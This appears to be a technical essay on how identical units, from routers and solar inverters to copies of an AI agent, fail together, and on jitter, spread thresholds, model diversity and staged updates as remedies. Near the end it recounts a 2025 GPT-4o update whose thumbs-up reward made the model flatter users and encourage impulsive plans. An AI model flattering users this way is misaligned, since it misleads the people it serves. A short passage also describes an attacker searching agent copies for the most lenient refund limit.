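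As routers are added to a network, their timing changes abruptly from independent to synchronized. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that this happens at around nine routers when the timer is 121 seconds, each update takes 0.11 seconds of work, and the timer varies randomly by up to 0.11 seconds either way. Raising the variation to 0.3 seconds moves the change to around 22 routers. A test with a few routers is therefore weak evidence of how a larger network will behave. Floyd and Jacobson caution that their analysis explains the change but may not predict the exact number of routers at which it occurs.

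Floyd and Jacobson found that breaking up the groups takes a surprisingly large amount of randomness. Random variation of at least ten times the processing time usually breaks them up quickly. A simpler rule is to draw each interval at random between half and one and a half times the normal period, so a 120-second timer would run for 60 to 180 seconds. The average number of updates stays the same.

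A timer that ignores the router's workload would also prevent the drift, but routers that start together, for example after a power cut, would stay synchronized. The same trade-off applies to copies of an AI agent that check a shared task list every two minutes. If each copy resets its timer only after finishing its work, and the work takes longer when several copies check at once, the copies may gradually end up checking at the same time.

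Other systems synchronize while waiting for a service to recover. Floyd and Jacobson cite an early version of the Sprite operating system, whose computers contacted a shared file server every 30 seconds. After the server failed and came back, many of the computers tried to recover at once, which delayed the recovery considerably.

### Retries that spread out

Software usually handles failed requests with exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing company, warns that this isn't enough, because programs that fail at the same time wait equally long and retry in clusters.

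Suppose an outage makes requests from 10,000 copies of an agent fail in the same second. The service then recovers, but it can handle only 1,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. If every copy waits one second before its first retry and doubles the wait after each failed retry, all the remaining copies retry in the same second each time. Each round serves 1,000 of them, so the last copies succeed on their tenth retry, 17 minutes after the outage, even though the service could have handled all the requests in ten seconds. If each copy instead waits a random time between 0 and 20 seconds, about 500 requests arrive per second and almost every copy succeeds on its first retry.

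This assumes that the service has recovered. During a longer outage, retries only add to the load, so AWS also advises limiting the number of retries. The cap and the jitter have to be chosen together, because with a cap of five retries and no jitter, half of the 10,000 copies would give up even though the service was working.

Jitter is now common in this kind of software. A 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* says that most of AWS's programming toolkits support it, and AWS's *Retry behavior* lists it as part of the default mode. But an agent may reach a service through other software, and AWS advises testing whether a backoff mechanism exists.

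### Refrigerators that draw lots

A random delay is a poor choice when the surrounding system needs help immediately. When a power station fails, refrigerators could support the grid by switching off for a few minutes, since their contents stay cold. But if they all follow the same fixed rule, they warm up and switch back on together. Angeli and Kountouriotis (2012), in *A Stochastic Approach to “Dynamic-Demand” Refrigerator Control*, call the resulting surge in demand unacceptable. They designed controllers that randomize each refrigerator's switching while keeping its temperature within a safe range.

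Vrettos, Ziras and Andersson (2016) write in *Fast and Reliable Primary Frequency Reserves From Refrigerators with Decentralized Stochastic Control* that this design reacts too slowly for the grid's fastest reserve, because it gradually changes the distribution of temperatures across the fleet. In their scheme, each refrigerator calculates a probability of switching immediately from the frequency it measures. The randomness decides which refrigerators act, so none has to wait. If a million refrigerators are running and a tenth of them must switch off, each does so with a probability of 10%. About 100,000 switch off, with a standard deviation of only 300.

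The scheme needed several additions to suit real refrigerators. A compressor can't restart immediately after stopping, it draws extra power when it starts, and people open the door. In simulations with recorded grid frequencies, the controller developed by Vrettos and colleagues outperformed an earlier random controller.

Some fleets may not need added randomness. Webborn (2019), in *Natural Heterogeneity Prevents Synchronization of Fridges With Deterministic Frequency Control*, concludes that the ordinary differences between refrigerators are enough to keep them from synchronizing. Copies of an AI agent run identical software, so their operator can't count on similar differences. Differences in their tasks may help, but these can disappear when every copy is waiting for the same service.

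### Lower peaks, longer delays

Jitter lowers peak demand without adding capacity. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies ask 50 reviewers for help at once and wait 5.25 minutes on average. If each copy first waits a random time of up to 20 minutes, about 50 requests arrive per minute, half of what the reviewers can answer, and there is hardly any queue. But the random delay averages ten minutes and each answer takes another half minute, so the average copy waits twice as long as before.

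For an orderly queue of this kind, jitter makes things worse. The operator would do better to let the copies send their requests immediately and sort the queue by urgency. Jitter is worth the delay if the peak itself does damage, for example by crashing a service, causing requests to fail and be retried, or crowding out other users. It also suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as a nightly report.

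The range of delays has to match the spare capacity:

minimum range = number of requests / spare requests per minute

If 1,000 requests are waiting and the service can answer an extra 100 a minute, the delays must be spread over at least ten minutes, and somewhat longer because random delays cluster. Doubling the fleet doubles that minimum. The British regulations allow for growth by requiring chargers to support delays of up to 30 minutes and to allow the maximum to be changed remotely. An operator of agents could use a similar remote setting but would have to protect it, because mistakenly setting it to zero would remove the random delay from every copy at once.

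### How randomness fails

Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If an operator starts 10,000 copies from one saved image that includes the seed, every copy may draw the same delay. Each copy's log looks normal on its own, but the operator can find the fault by starting 1,000 copies, triggering them together and comparing their delays.

An ordinary random-number generator in the surrounding software should choose the delay, because it is more reliable and easier to test than the language model. Experiments by Ballestero and colleagues suggest that copies of the model may well pick the same delay.

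Random thresholds can also bunch together in a small fleet. If 10,000 copies each draw one of ten values, each value gets about 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 30. With 20 copies, the average is two per value and the standard deviation is 1.3, so some values may get five copies and others none. Thresholds should therefore be assigned in small fleets, and also in fleets where a few copies handle most of the work. In the latter, the assignment should spread the work evenly across the thresholds, rather than the number of copies.

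Coarse measurements can also undo a spread. Suppose copies are given four different stopping thresholds between 6 and 9% failures, but each copy calculates its failure rate from its last 20 requests. One more failure moves the reading from 5 to 10%, so every copy stops at the same reading. The German ordinance sets separate values for inverters with coarse and fine settings because of a similar limit.

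An attacker can exploit differences between copies by searching for the one that suits them best. Suppose each copy in a shop's fleet can approve refunds alone up to a limit, and the limits are spread evenly between €50 and €150. A customer who reaches nine copies at random can expect the highest limit among them to be about €140. Randomizing each decision separately doesn't help against repeated attempts either. If a fraudulent claim has a 5% chance of being approved each time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. An attacker who wants to stop the fleet would instead look for the copy that the smallest disturbance can stop. Stopping it does little damage unless its work passes to other copies and pushes them over their own thresholds.

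Testing also takes more work. With 13 thresholds instead of one, testers need to check the fleet just below and just above each one, and also check the combinations that could cascade. With random delays, the order of events changes from run to run. To be 95% confident that a harmful order occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without one. Each copy should record its threshold, its random seed and the delays it draws so that the tester can repeat a run that went wrong.

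### What may vary between copies of an AI agent

An operator can vary the timing of copies' actions much more freely than their permissions. Where a threshold protects against harm, the operator should fix the safe limit and then spread the thresholds only on its cautious side. If a refund of more than €100 always needs a person's approval, copies can start asking for approval at different amounts between €80 and €100. A customer who searches for the most generous copy will then find only a limit that the shop has already accepted. Reviewers will get a few more requests.

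| Setting | May it vary? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reports, backups and restarts | Yes | Random start within a permitted period |
| Expiry of access credentials | Yes | Different dates, none later than the security limit |
| Retries after a failed request | Yes | Growing random delays and a maximum number |
| Return to work after an outage | Yes | Planned groups, with the most important tasks first |
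| Point at which a copy slows down or asks for help | On the cautious side only | Assigned thresholds |
| Spending caps, access rights and legal limits | No | The same limit for every copy |
| Response to an emergency stop | No | Immediate for every copy |

The German ordinance makes a similar distinction. It spreads the values at which older inverters disconnect, but any additional protective device between a plant and the grid must have the same outer limits, 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. An inverter with a threshold of 52 Hz would widen the spread, but it would keep feeding the grid after other equipment had disconnected.

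Even a permitted difference can be unfair. If two customers submit identical insurance claims and one copy pays immediately while another refers the claim to a person, the second customer has reason to complain. Here the copies should apply the same threshold, and the operator can spread the load by sending less urgent referrals later. Planned stages also raise the question of who has to wait, but at least someone has decided the order and can defend it. In a shop, copies that write advertisements could pause first, those that take new orders next, and those that handle refunds or report dangerous products last. Each group's combined effect still has to stay within the reserve.

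## Mixing different models and manufacturers

Varying the settings of identical units works only for triggers that have a setting. Spreading the thresholds of the Californian inverters between 57 and 59 Hz would have changed nothing, because a false reading below 57 Hz is below all of them. A tendency that a language model learned in training has no threshold to vary. Design diversity goes further by using controllers that are built differently, such as inverters from several manufacturers or agents that run on several models. The operator hopes that a fault in one design will be absent from the others, but designs from different companies often share faults.

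### What a small share of common failures does

Suppose two controllers each fail in one hour out of 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in a million hours. Now suppose that 10% of each controller's failures have a cause that stops both. The probability that both fail is then:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001008

Both controllers fail together about once in ten thousand hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Common causes account for more than 99% of these joint failures, so removing other faults hardly helps. Adding a third controller that the same causes can stop hardly helps either, because all three still fail together about once in ten thousand hours, compared with once in a billion if their failures were independent. Halving the share of each controller's failures that come from common causes, from 10% to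 5%, roughly halves the joint failures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of whether separately built designs fail independently. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined a method in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

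The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, compared with fewer than one if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two cases.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of 180 degrees as well as if the angle is zero. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

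The result comes from a single problem and short programs, of at most 1,004 lines. Diversity still helped on average. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case only about 2% of the time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been roughly 600 times as reliable. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

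### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Teams that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they face the same difficulties. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. For each input, let θ be the proportion of programs that would fail on it, out of all those that teams might write. The probability that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is:

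(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely in a real task.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). This matches the earlier result with a 10% common share, although these teams shared no code and made their mistakes separately.

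Adding versions therefore helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but under the model the designers need 17. If some inputs cause more than half of all possible programs to fail, adding versions can even make the majority vote less reliable.

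*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) applied the same idea to copies of a language model that infer the hidden traits of a teammate. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Most of the improvement came from removing errors that only some of the copies made.

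Which inputs are hard depends partly on the development method, so designers can try to reduce joint failures by using different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately do this. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance. In the example above, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, and half of these are hard for both. Joint failures drop to one in twenty thousand. If no input is hard for both, the programs never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

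If the methods are equally good and one working version is enough, it is best to spread the versions across the methods as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, a split of 2, 2 and 1 is better than 3, 1 and 1. But a very different method can make the system less reliable if its programs fail much more often, because they may then also fail on most of the inputs on which the better method's programs fail.

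### Different companies, similar mistakes

The fact that two language models come from different companies is weak evidence that they use different methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and one called Helm, run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, Kim and colleagues checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer.

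| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if errors were random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

More accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. A mix of the best models from different suppliers may therefore be less diverse than it appears. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

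Models can easily share more wrong answers than random errors would produce, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. The measure also leaves out how often two models are both wrong, which tends to fall as models improve. Even so, models also make similar errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among people, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three forecasters helps about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

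### Whether mixing reduces joint failures

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) suggests that mixing models helps, but not by much. The study had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

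Their formula helps to explain why. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

joint errors = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Lowering the correlation helps less when errors are common, because p₁p₂ is then large and doesn't depend on the correlation. With error rates of 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint errors by about a sixth. With error rates of 0.1%, nearly all joint errors come from the correlation, and the same reduction cuts them by more than a quarter. Dangerous triggers in a fleet are usually rare, so mixing models should help more in a fleet than it did in this experiment. But even with r at 0.26, two models with error rates of 0.1% fail together about 260 times as often as independent ones would.

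Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the pairwise correlations implied a rate of about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. An operator should still count how many models respond to each event instead of relying on an average correlation.

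Measured differences are a better guide to choosing models than company names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers compress together, since answers with similar structure compress better. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The measure needs no answer key, so an operator could use it to shortlist models, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tested it on agents that use tools.

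### How many groups a fleet needs

In most fleets of AI agents, each agent handles its own task and the agents don't vote. Mixing models can therefore limit how many agents make the same mistake at once, but it doesn't correct the mistakes.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents and the surrounding system can absorb 3,000 simultaneous actions. Four equal groups of 2,500, each on a different model, stay within that reserve only if no trigger crosses from one group to another. A trigger that reaches two groups sets off 5,000 agents. If a trigger can reach j whole groups, then:

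minimum number of equal groups = j × number of agents / reserve

Rounded up, this gives seven groups for triggers that reach two of them, and ten for triggers that reach three.

A trigger may also set off all the agents in one group and only some in the others. The table shows how large a share of the other groups can be set off before the total exceeds 3,000.

| Equal groups | Agents in each group | Largest safe share of the other groups |
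|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 20 | 500 | 26% |

The safe share stays below 30%, no matter how many groups there are. If a trigger sets off more than 30% of agents on every model, mixing models can't keep the fleet within its reserve, and the operator needs a gentler response, a delay or a larger reserve.

The size of the largest group matters more than the number of models. If half of a 10,000-agent fleet runs on the best model and the rest is split among nine others, the fleet has ten models, but its largest group still has 5,000 agents. Adding agents also reduces the margin, because each group gets larger. Four equal groups are enough for 12,000 agents but not for 13,000.

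Which agents act together also depends on the trigger. Four models that run on two hosting services form four groups for a learned trigger, but two groups of 5,000 for an outage at one host. If all the agents use the same software framework, a retry rule in that framework makes them a single group of 10,000. The operator therefore has to repeat the calculation for each part that agents may share, including their instructions and data sources. They also have to check fallback rules, because if one model becomes unavailable and its 2,500 agents all switch to another, the second model's group grows to 5,000.

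Shared documents also led inverters from different manufacturers in California to act alike. Many manufacturers misread the same NERC table, and some grid companies' connection contracts allowed inverters to pause their output at low voltage. Agents on different models can likewise act together if they all follow one company policy or one supplier's instructions.

The operator can estimate how far the groups have triggers in common by running the same test events on every model. For each event, the operator measures the share of agents in each group that act, multiplies it by the group's size, and adds the results. The total is the expected number of simultaneous actions, which the operator compares with the reserve.

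### What variety costs

A mix usually includes models that the operator would not otherwise choose. Suppose the best model makes a mistake in 1% of tasks and three others do so in 2%. A fleet split equally among the four averages 1.75%, so if it handles a million tasks a day, it makes 17,500 mistakes instead of 10,000. If each mistake costs €1, the extra ones cost about €2.7 million a year. To be worthwhile, the mix has to prevent joint failures that would cost at least that much.

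Mixing models may also make agents worse at working together. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than single-model teams of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most scored higher on basic tasks. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that teams drawn from two models did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons. But one mixed team solved 62% of a set of mathematics problems, while the two models' own teams solved 39% and 21%. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that 30 copies of a model debating hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety in their answers than a single agent. Mixing models was the only change they tested that raised this limit on variety. Operators can't safely predict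 how mixing models will affect a particular team, so they should measure it.

A fleet with more models needs more testing. The earlier search with 3,000 events takes 30,000 runs for one model and 120,000 for four, and the operator has to repeat part of it whenever a supplier updates a model. The fleet also has more faults in total. If each model has five unknown triggers, four models may have as many as 20, so some part of the fleet stops more often, though fewer agents stop each time.

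Mixing manufacturers also makes repairs harder. One manufacturer could correct the frequency error in California, but when several are involved, each has to find its own version of a fault, fix it and test the fix.

Littlewood and colleagues describe how aircraft makers have weighed these drawbacks differently. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor.

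The largest expense of using several versions of a program used to be writing them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced this expense, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again. This could help an operator vary the software around its agents, but if one model writes every version, they may all contain that model's typical mistakes.

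### The monoculture debate

Computer security specialists have made a similar argument against monocultures, which are populations of computers that run the same software. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six others warned that one flaw could expose most of the world's computers at once because they ran Microsoft's operating system. They wanted governments to reduce this dependence.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this view was too simple. Many attacks exploit badly configured computers or misplaced trust, and uniform systems are easier to configure and maintain. Birman and Schneider favoured a monoculture combined with automatic variation, such as arranging each computer's memory differently, so that an attack tailored to one computer fails on most others. Operators of AI agents have no equally dependable method, since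 rewording a model's instructions or raising its temperature only partly reduces agreement between copies.

Economists and computer scientists have had a similar debate about hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants whom a language model rates highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. Kim and colleagues also cite a counterargument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find work either way and those who receive offers have more firms to choose from.

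Whether uniformity is dangerous depends partly on how many errors it takes to cause harm. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, making the errors fully shared instead of independent raises the probability of harm from 4% to 20%. If one wrong belief is enough, the same change lowers it from 36% to 20%.

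A mix of models can reduce the risk of overloading a payment service, because that takes thousands of agents acting at once. But a single agent can leak a customer database, and a fleet with four models gives an attacker four chances to find a weak one. The operator could therefore spread routine orders and enquiries over several models, but give database access only to agents running the model that has withstood the most testing.

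## Changing the settings of a fleet already in use

A gentler response, a spread of thresholds or a new model helps only once it is installed on the units already in use. Germany's solar retrofit took years, largely because electricians had to visit most of the systems. An operator of AI agents can update every copy within minutes, but any mistake in the update spreads just as quickly.

### Germany's visits to 315,000 solar systems

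The German retrofit covered about 315,000 systems totaling 9 GW, an average of 29 kW each. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* made the gradual curve the first choice, a similar curve from a guideline for medium-voltage plants the second, and fixed thresholds the last resort. The planners expected the two curves to cover about a third of the work. They also put the curves' share at 4 GW, which is 44% of the capacity, so the third probably refers to the number of systems.

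Remote changes were often possible only for systems far larger than 100 kilowatts. The planners therefore assumed 8,500 to 11,000 retrofits a month over about three years, starting with the largest systems. They estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 per system. This excluded administrative costs at network operators and inverter manufacturers, as well as up to €2 million for adjusting standby generators, which supply local networks during maintenance and have to work alongside the solar inverters.

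Small rooftop systems were exempt because a retrofit visit costs roughly the same whatever the system's size. At the estimated prices, the average retrofit cost €7 to €19 per kilowatt, but the same visit to a 5-kilowatt system would have cost nearly six times as much per kilowatt.

The ordinance took effect on 26 July 2012. As Döring describes, distribution network operators contacted the owners and hired the electricians. Electricity customers paid through network charges and the renewable energy levy. Owners paid nothing, which seems fair, since they had only followed the rule in force when they installed their systems. But those who didn't cooperate could lose the guaranteed price for their solar power.

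The deadline of 31 December 2014 was unrealistic. Döring put the number of systems at about 400,000, and the network operators only began contacting owners around the end of 2012. Finishing in the remaining 24 months would have required nearly 17,000 retrofits a month, about 50% more than the fastest planned pace. In August 2014, pv magazine reported that about half the systems had new settings. Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed the delay on the number of parties involved, since each retrofit needed a network operator, an owner, an installer and a manufacturer. That December, ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish by the end of 2015, or possibly 2016.

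Part of the work was avoidable, because the new settings were voluntary for new systems from April 2011 and became compulsory only in January 2012. Until then, owners could still install systems with the old threshold while engineers planned how to remove it.

Germany substantially reduced its own risk. ENTSO-E's figures imply that the planned retrofits would leave about 1,750 MW of German capacity with a 50.2 Hz threshold, down from 15,450 MW. On a sunny day, that capacity would produce about 1,330 MW, well within Germany's share of the 4,500 MW limit. But the grid could still lose about 4,900 MW from units in other countries, whose combined share of the limit was about 1,340 MW, so the German retrofit could not make the continental grid safe by itself.

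### Britain's programme and the power cut of 9 August 2019

Britain had to change the islanding protection on its small generators. Some generators disconnected when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. Others used vector shift protection, which reacts to a sudden jump in the voltage wave. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* lists the new requirements. Generators in the first group must tolerate frequency changes of up to 1 Hz per second and wait half a second before disconnecting. Those in the second group must stop using vector shift for islanding protection.

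The industry was already planning this programme when a power cut demonstrated the danger. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The grid's protection cleared the fault within 0.08 seconds, but generators disconnected in quick succession. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, gives these losses:

| What stopped | Output lost | Apparent cause |
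|---|---|---|
| Small generators | about 150 MW | Vector shift protection reacted to the fault |
| Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Its voltage control became unstable |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | Its speed sensors disagreed |
| More small generators | 350 to 430 MW | The frequency fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second |
| Gas turbine at Little Barford, a minute later | 210 MW | Steam pressure was too high |
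| More small generators | about 200 MW | Probably thresholds at 49 Hz |

The system operator held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment cut off 1.15 million customers. This removed 892 MW of demand from local networks, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, so about 550 MW of small generation had probably gone offline as well. Ofgem could not explain that loss. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

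Without the old islanding settings, the first losses would have been 981 MW, just within the reserve. The new settings might still not have prevented the power cut, because the companies paid to provide fast reserve delivered 14 to 17% less than they should have, and the gas turbine would probably still have stopped.

In Britain, generators above 5 MW should have stopped using the sensitive frequency-change setting after a 2014 rule change, and a 2010 change allowed them to set their low-frequency threshold as low as 47 Hz. Ofgem nevertheless received reports that some of these generators had reduced their output, and it suspected that some had never changed their thresholds. It also heard that manufacturers may have put settings inside equipment without the owners or network operators knowing. *GB power disruption 9 August 2019 final report*, from E3C, a committee of government, the regulator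 and the industry, called for a review of the programme's timetable and possibly a wider scope.

The programme opened in September 2019 and paid owners to make the change. The *Window One Report* from National Grid ESO, the system operator now called NESO, counts 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 MW for about £6 million. That is about £3,100 per site but only £1.40 per kilowatt, because the average site had more than 2 MW. According to Utility Week, managing the risk from the old settings had been costing £150 to £200 million a year, far more than the first round's payments.

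Owners of sites between 11 kilowatts and 50 MW had to comply by 1 September 2022, according to SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme*. The programme ended in March 2023, but several thousand very small sites were still not compliant in 2025. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report Data Handbook* (2025) lists about 2,110 MW of generation with old settings, including 1,717 MW with vector shift. More than half of that total is a safety margin for uncertainty. Only part of the vector shift capacity would respond to any one fault, but NESO still has to plan for generators whose settings it can't confirm.

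A simple formula shows why the change was valuable. Let E be the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds, and P the sudden loss in gigawatts. On a 50 Hz grid, the frequency at first falls at this rate:

rate in Hz per second = 50 × P / (2 × E)

To keep the rate below 0.5 Hz per second after a loss of 1.8 GW, the remaining machines must store 90 gigawatt-seconds of energy. Keeping it below the old trigger of 0.125 Hz per second would require 360 gigawatt-seconds. The operator can therefore run far fewer spinning machines if no generators disconnect at the old trigger.

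NESO lowered its minimum from 140 to 130 in February 2024 and to 120 that June, then reviewed how the grid had performed. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) proposed a further cut to 102, which would save about £96 million a year. New fast reserves also made this possible, so the programme is only part of the reason.

### Hawaii's update in one day

In 2015, Hawaiian Electric and the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings on about 800,000 microinverters, small units attached to individual solar panels, on Oahu in a single day. They made up about 60% of the island's distributed solar capacity and delivered up to 140 MW, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In one day 800000 microinverters remotely retrofitted on Oahu*. The old settings made them switch off at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency, while the new ones let them ride through brief disturbances.

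Enphase could do this because its central computers already exchanged data with every microinverter every five minutes, so it only had to send new values. Enphase Energy's own estimate, in *Enphase's software-defined microinverters and remote upgrade*, is that avoiding visits saved tens of millions of dollars. This is plausible, since about 31,000 customers had these systems and a saving of $20 million would be about $650 per home, slightly more than the highest German estimate per system.

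The remote link could change only what the hardware already supported. The microinverters couldn't supply the reactive power needed to regulate voltage, and adding that function required a new generation of devices.

Because the update was so fast, an error in it could also have affected every microinverter at once. A wrong value that switched them all off on a sunny day could have removed up to 140 MW, and island grids are more sensitive to disturbances than large ones. In Germany, 11,000 retrofits a month changed about 314 MW of capacity, so a faulty setting would have taken more than nine months to reach 3 GW. The planners didn't choose this pace for safety, but it would have left plenty of time to notice the error and limit the damage.

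### Two updates that went wrong

The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that watches computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One rule needed a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computers. Earlier files of this type had worked because none of their rules checked the 21st value.

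CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them crashed again before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The update went out as quickly as the one in Hawaii, but much of the repair was slow because, like the German retrofit, it had to be done one machine at a time.

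Customers could already choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program, but that choice didn't apply to files of detection rules, which went to everyone because they had to counter new attacks quickly. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers control over when to receive them. It also added a check on the number of inputs, tested the files more thoroughly and hired outside reviewers.

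On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, though the update caused no crash. OpenAI said that several training changes had each seemed useful separately but probably did harm in combination. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

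OpenAI had tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the new version anyway. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

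OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems could block a release even if test scores and user ratings were good. It also promised tests for flattery, a trial phase for volunteers and clearer announcements of small updates. CrowdStrike's file would have failed on the first few computers, so even a brief trial could have stopped it. OpenAI did run a trial, but flattery raised the ratings it relied on.

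### A procedure for AI fleets

An operator who finds a dangerous trigger should first stop launching copies that have it. ENTSO-E also recommended this first, ahead of any further retrofits. For AI agents, this means correcting the template, saved image or default from which new copies start. Otherwise, automatic scaling may add copies with the old settings faster than the operator can replace them.

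The next step is to list every copy in service, with its model version, instructions, tools, surrounding software and remote settings, since all of these affect its behaviour. The list should also show when each copy last reported its version, and a copy that hasn't reported should count as having the old one. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the operator should ask for a fixed version or treat each change as a new, untested version.

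The operator then updates the fleet in stages. The limit applies to all the copies on the new version, not just those added in the latest stage. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 copies with a reserve of 3,000 simultaneous actions, two stages of 2,500 are each below the reserve, but after the second, 5,000 copies share any new fault. The operator therefore has to find serious faults before the total passes 3,000. A possible schedule is:

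| Copies on the new version | Wait before the next stage | Faults likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One hour | Crashes and failed restarts |
| 1,000 | Two days | Changed behaviour in ordinary work |
| 2,500 | Until after a month's end | Triggers that appear in busy periods |
| 10,000 | | |

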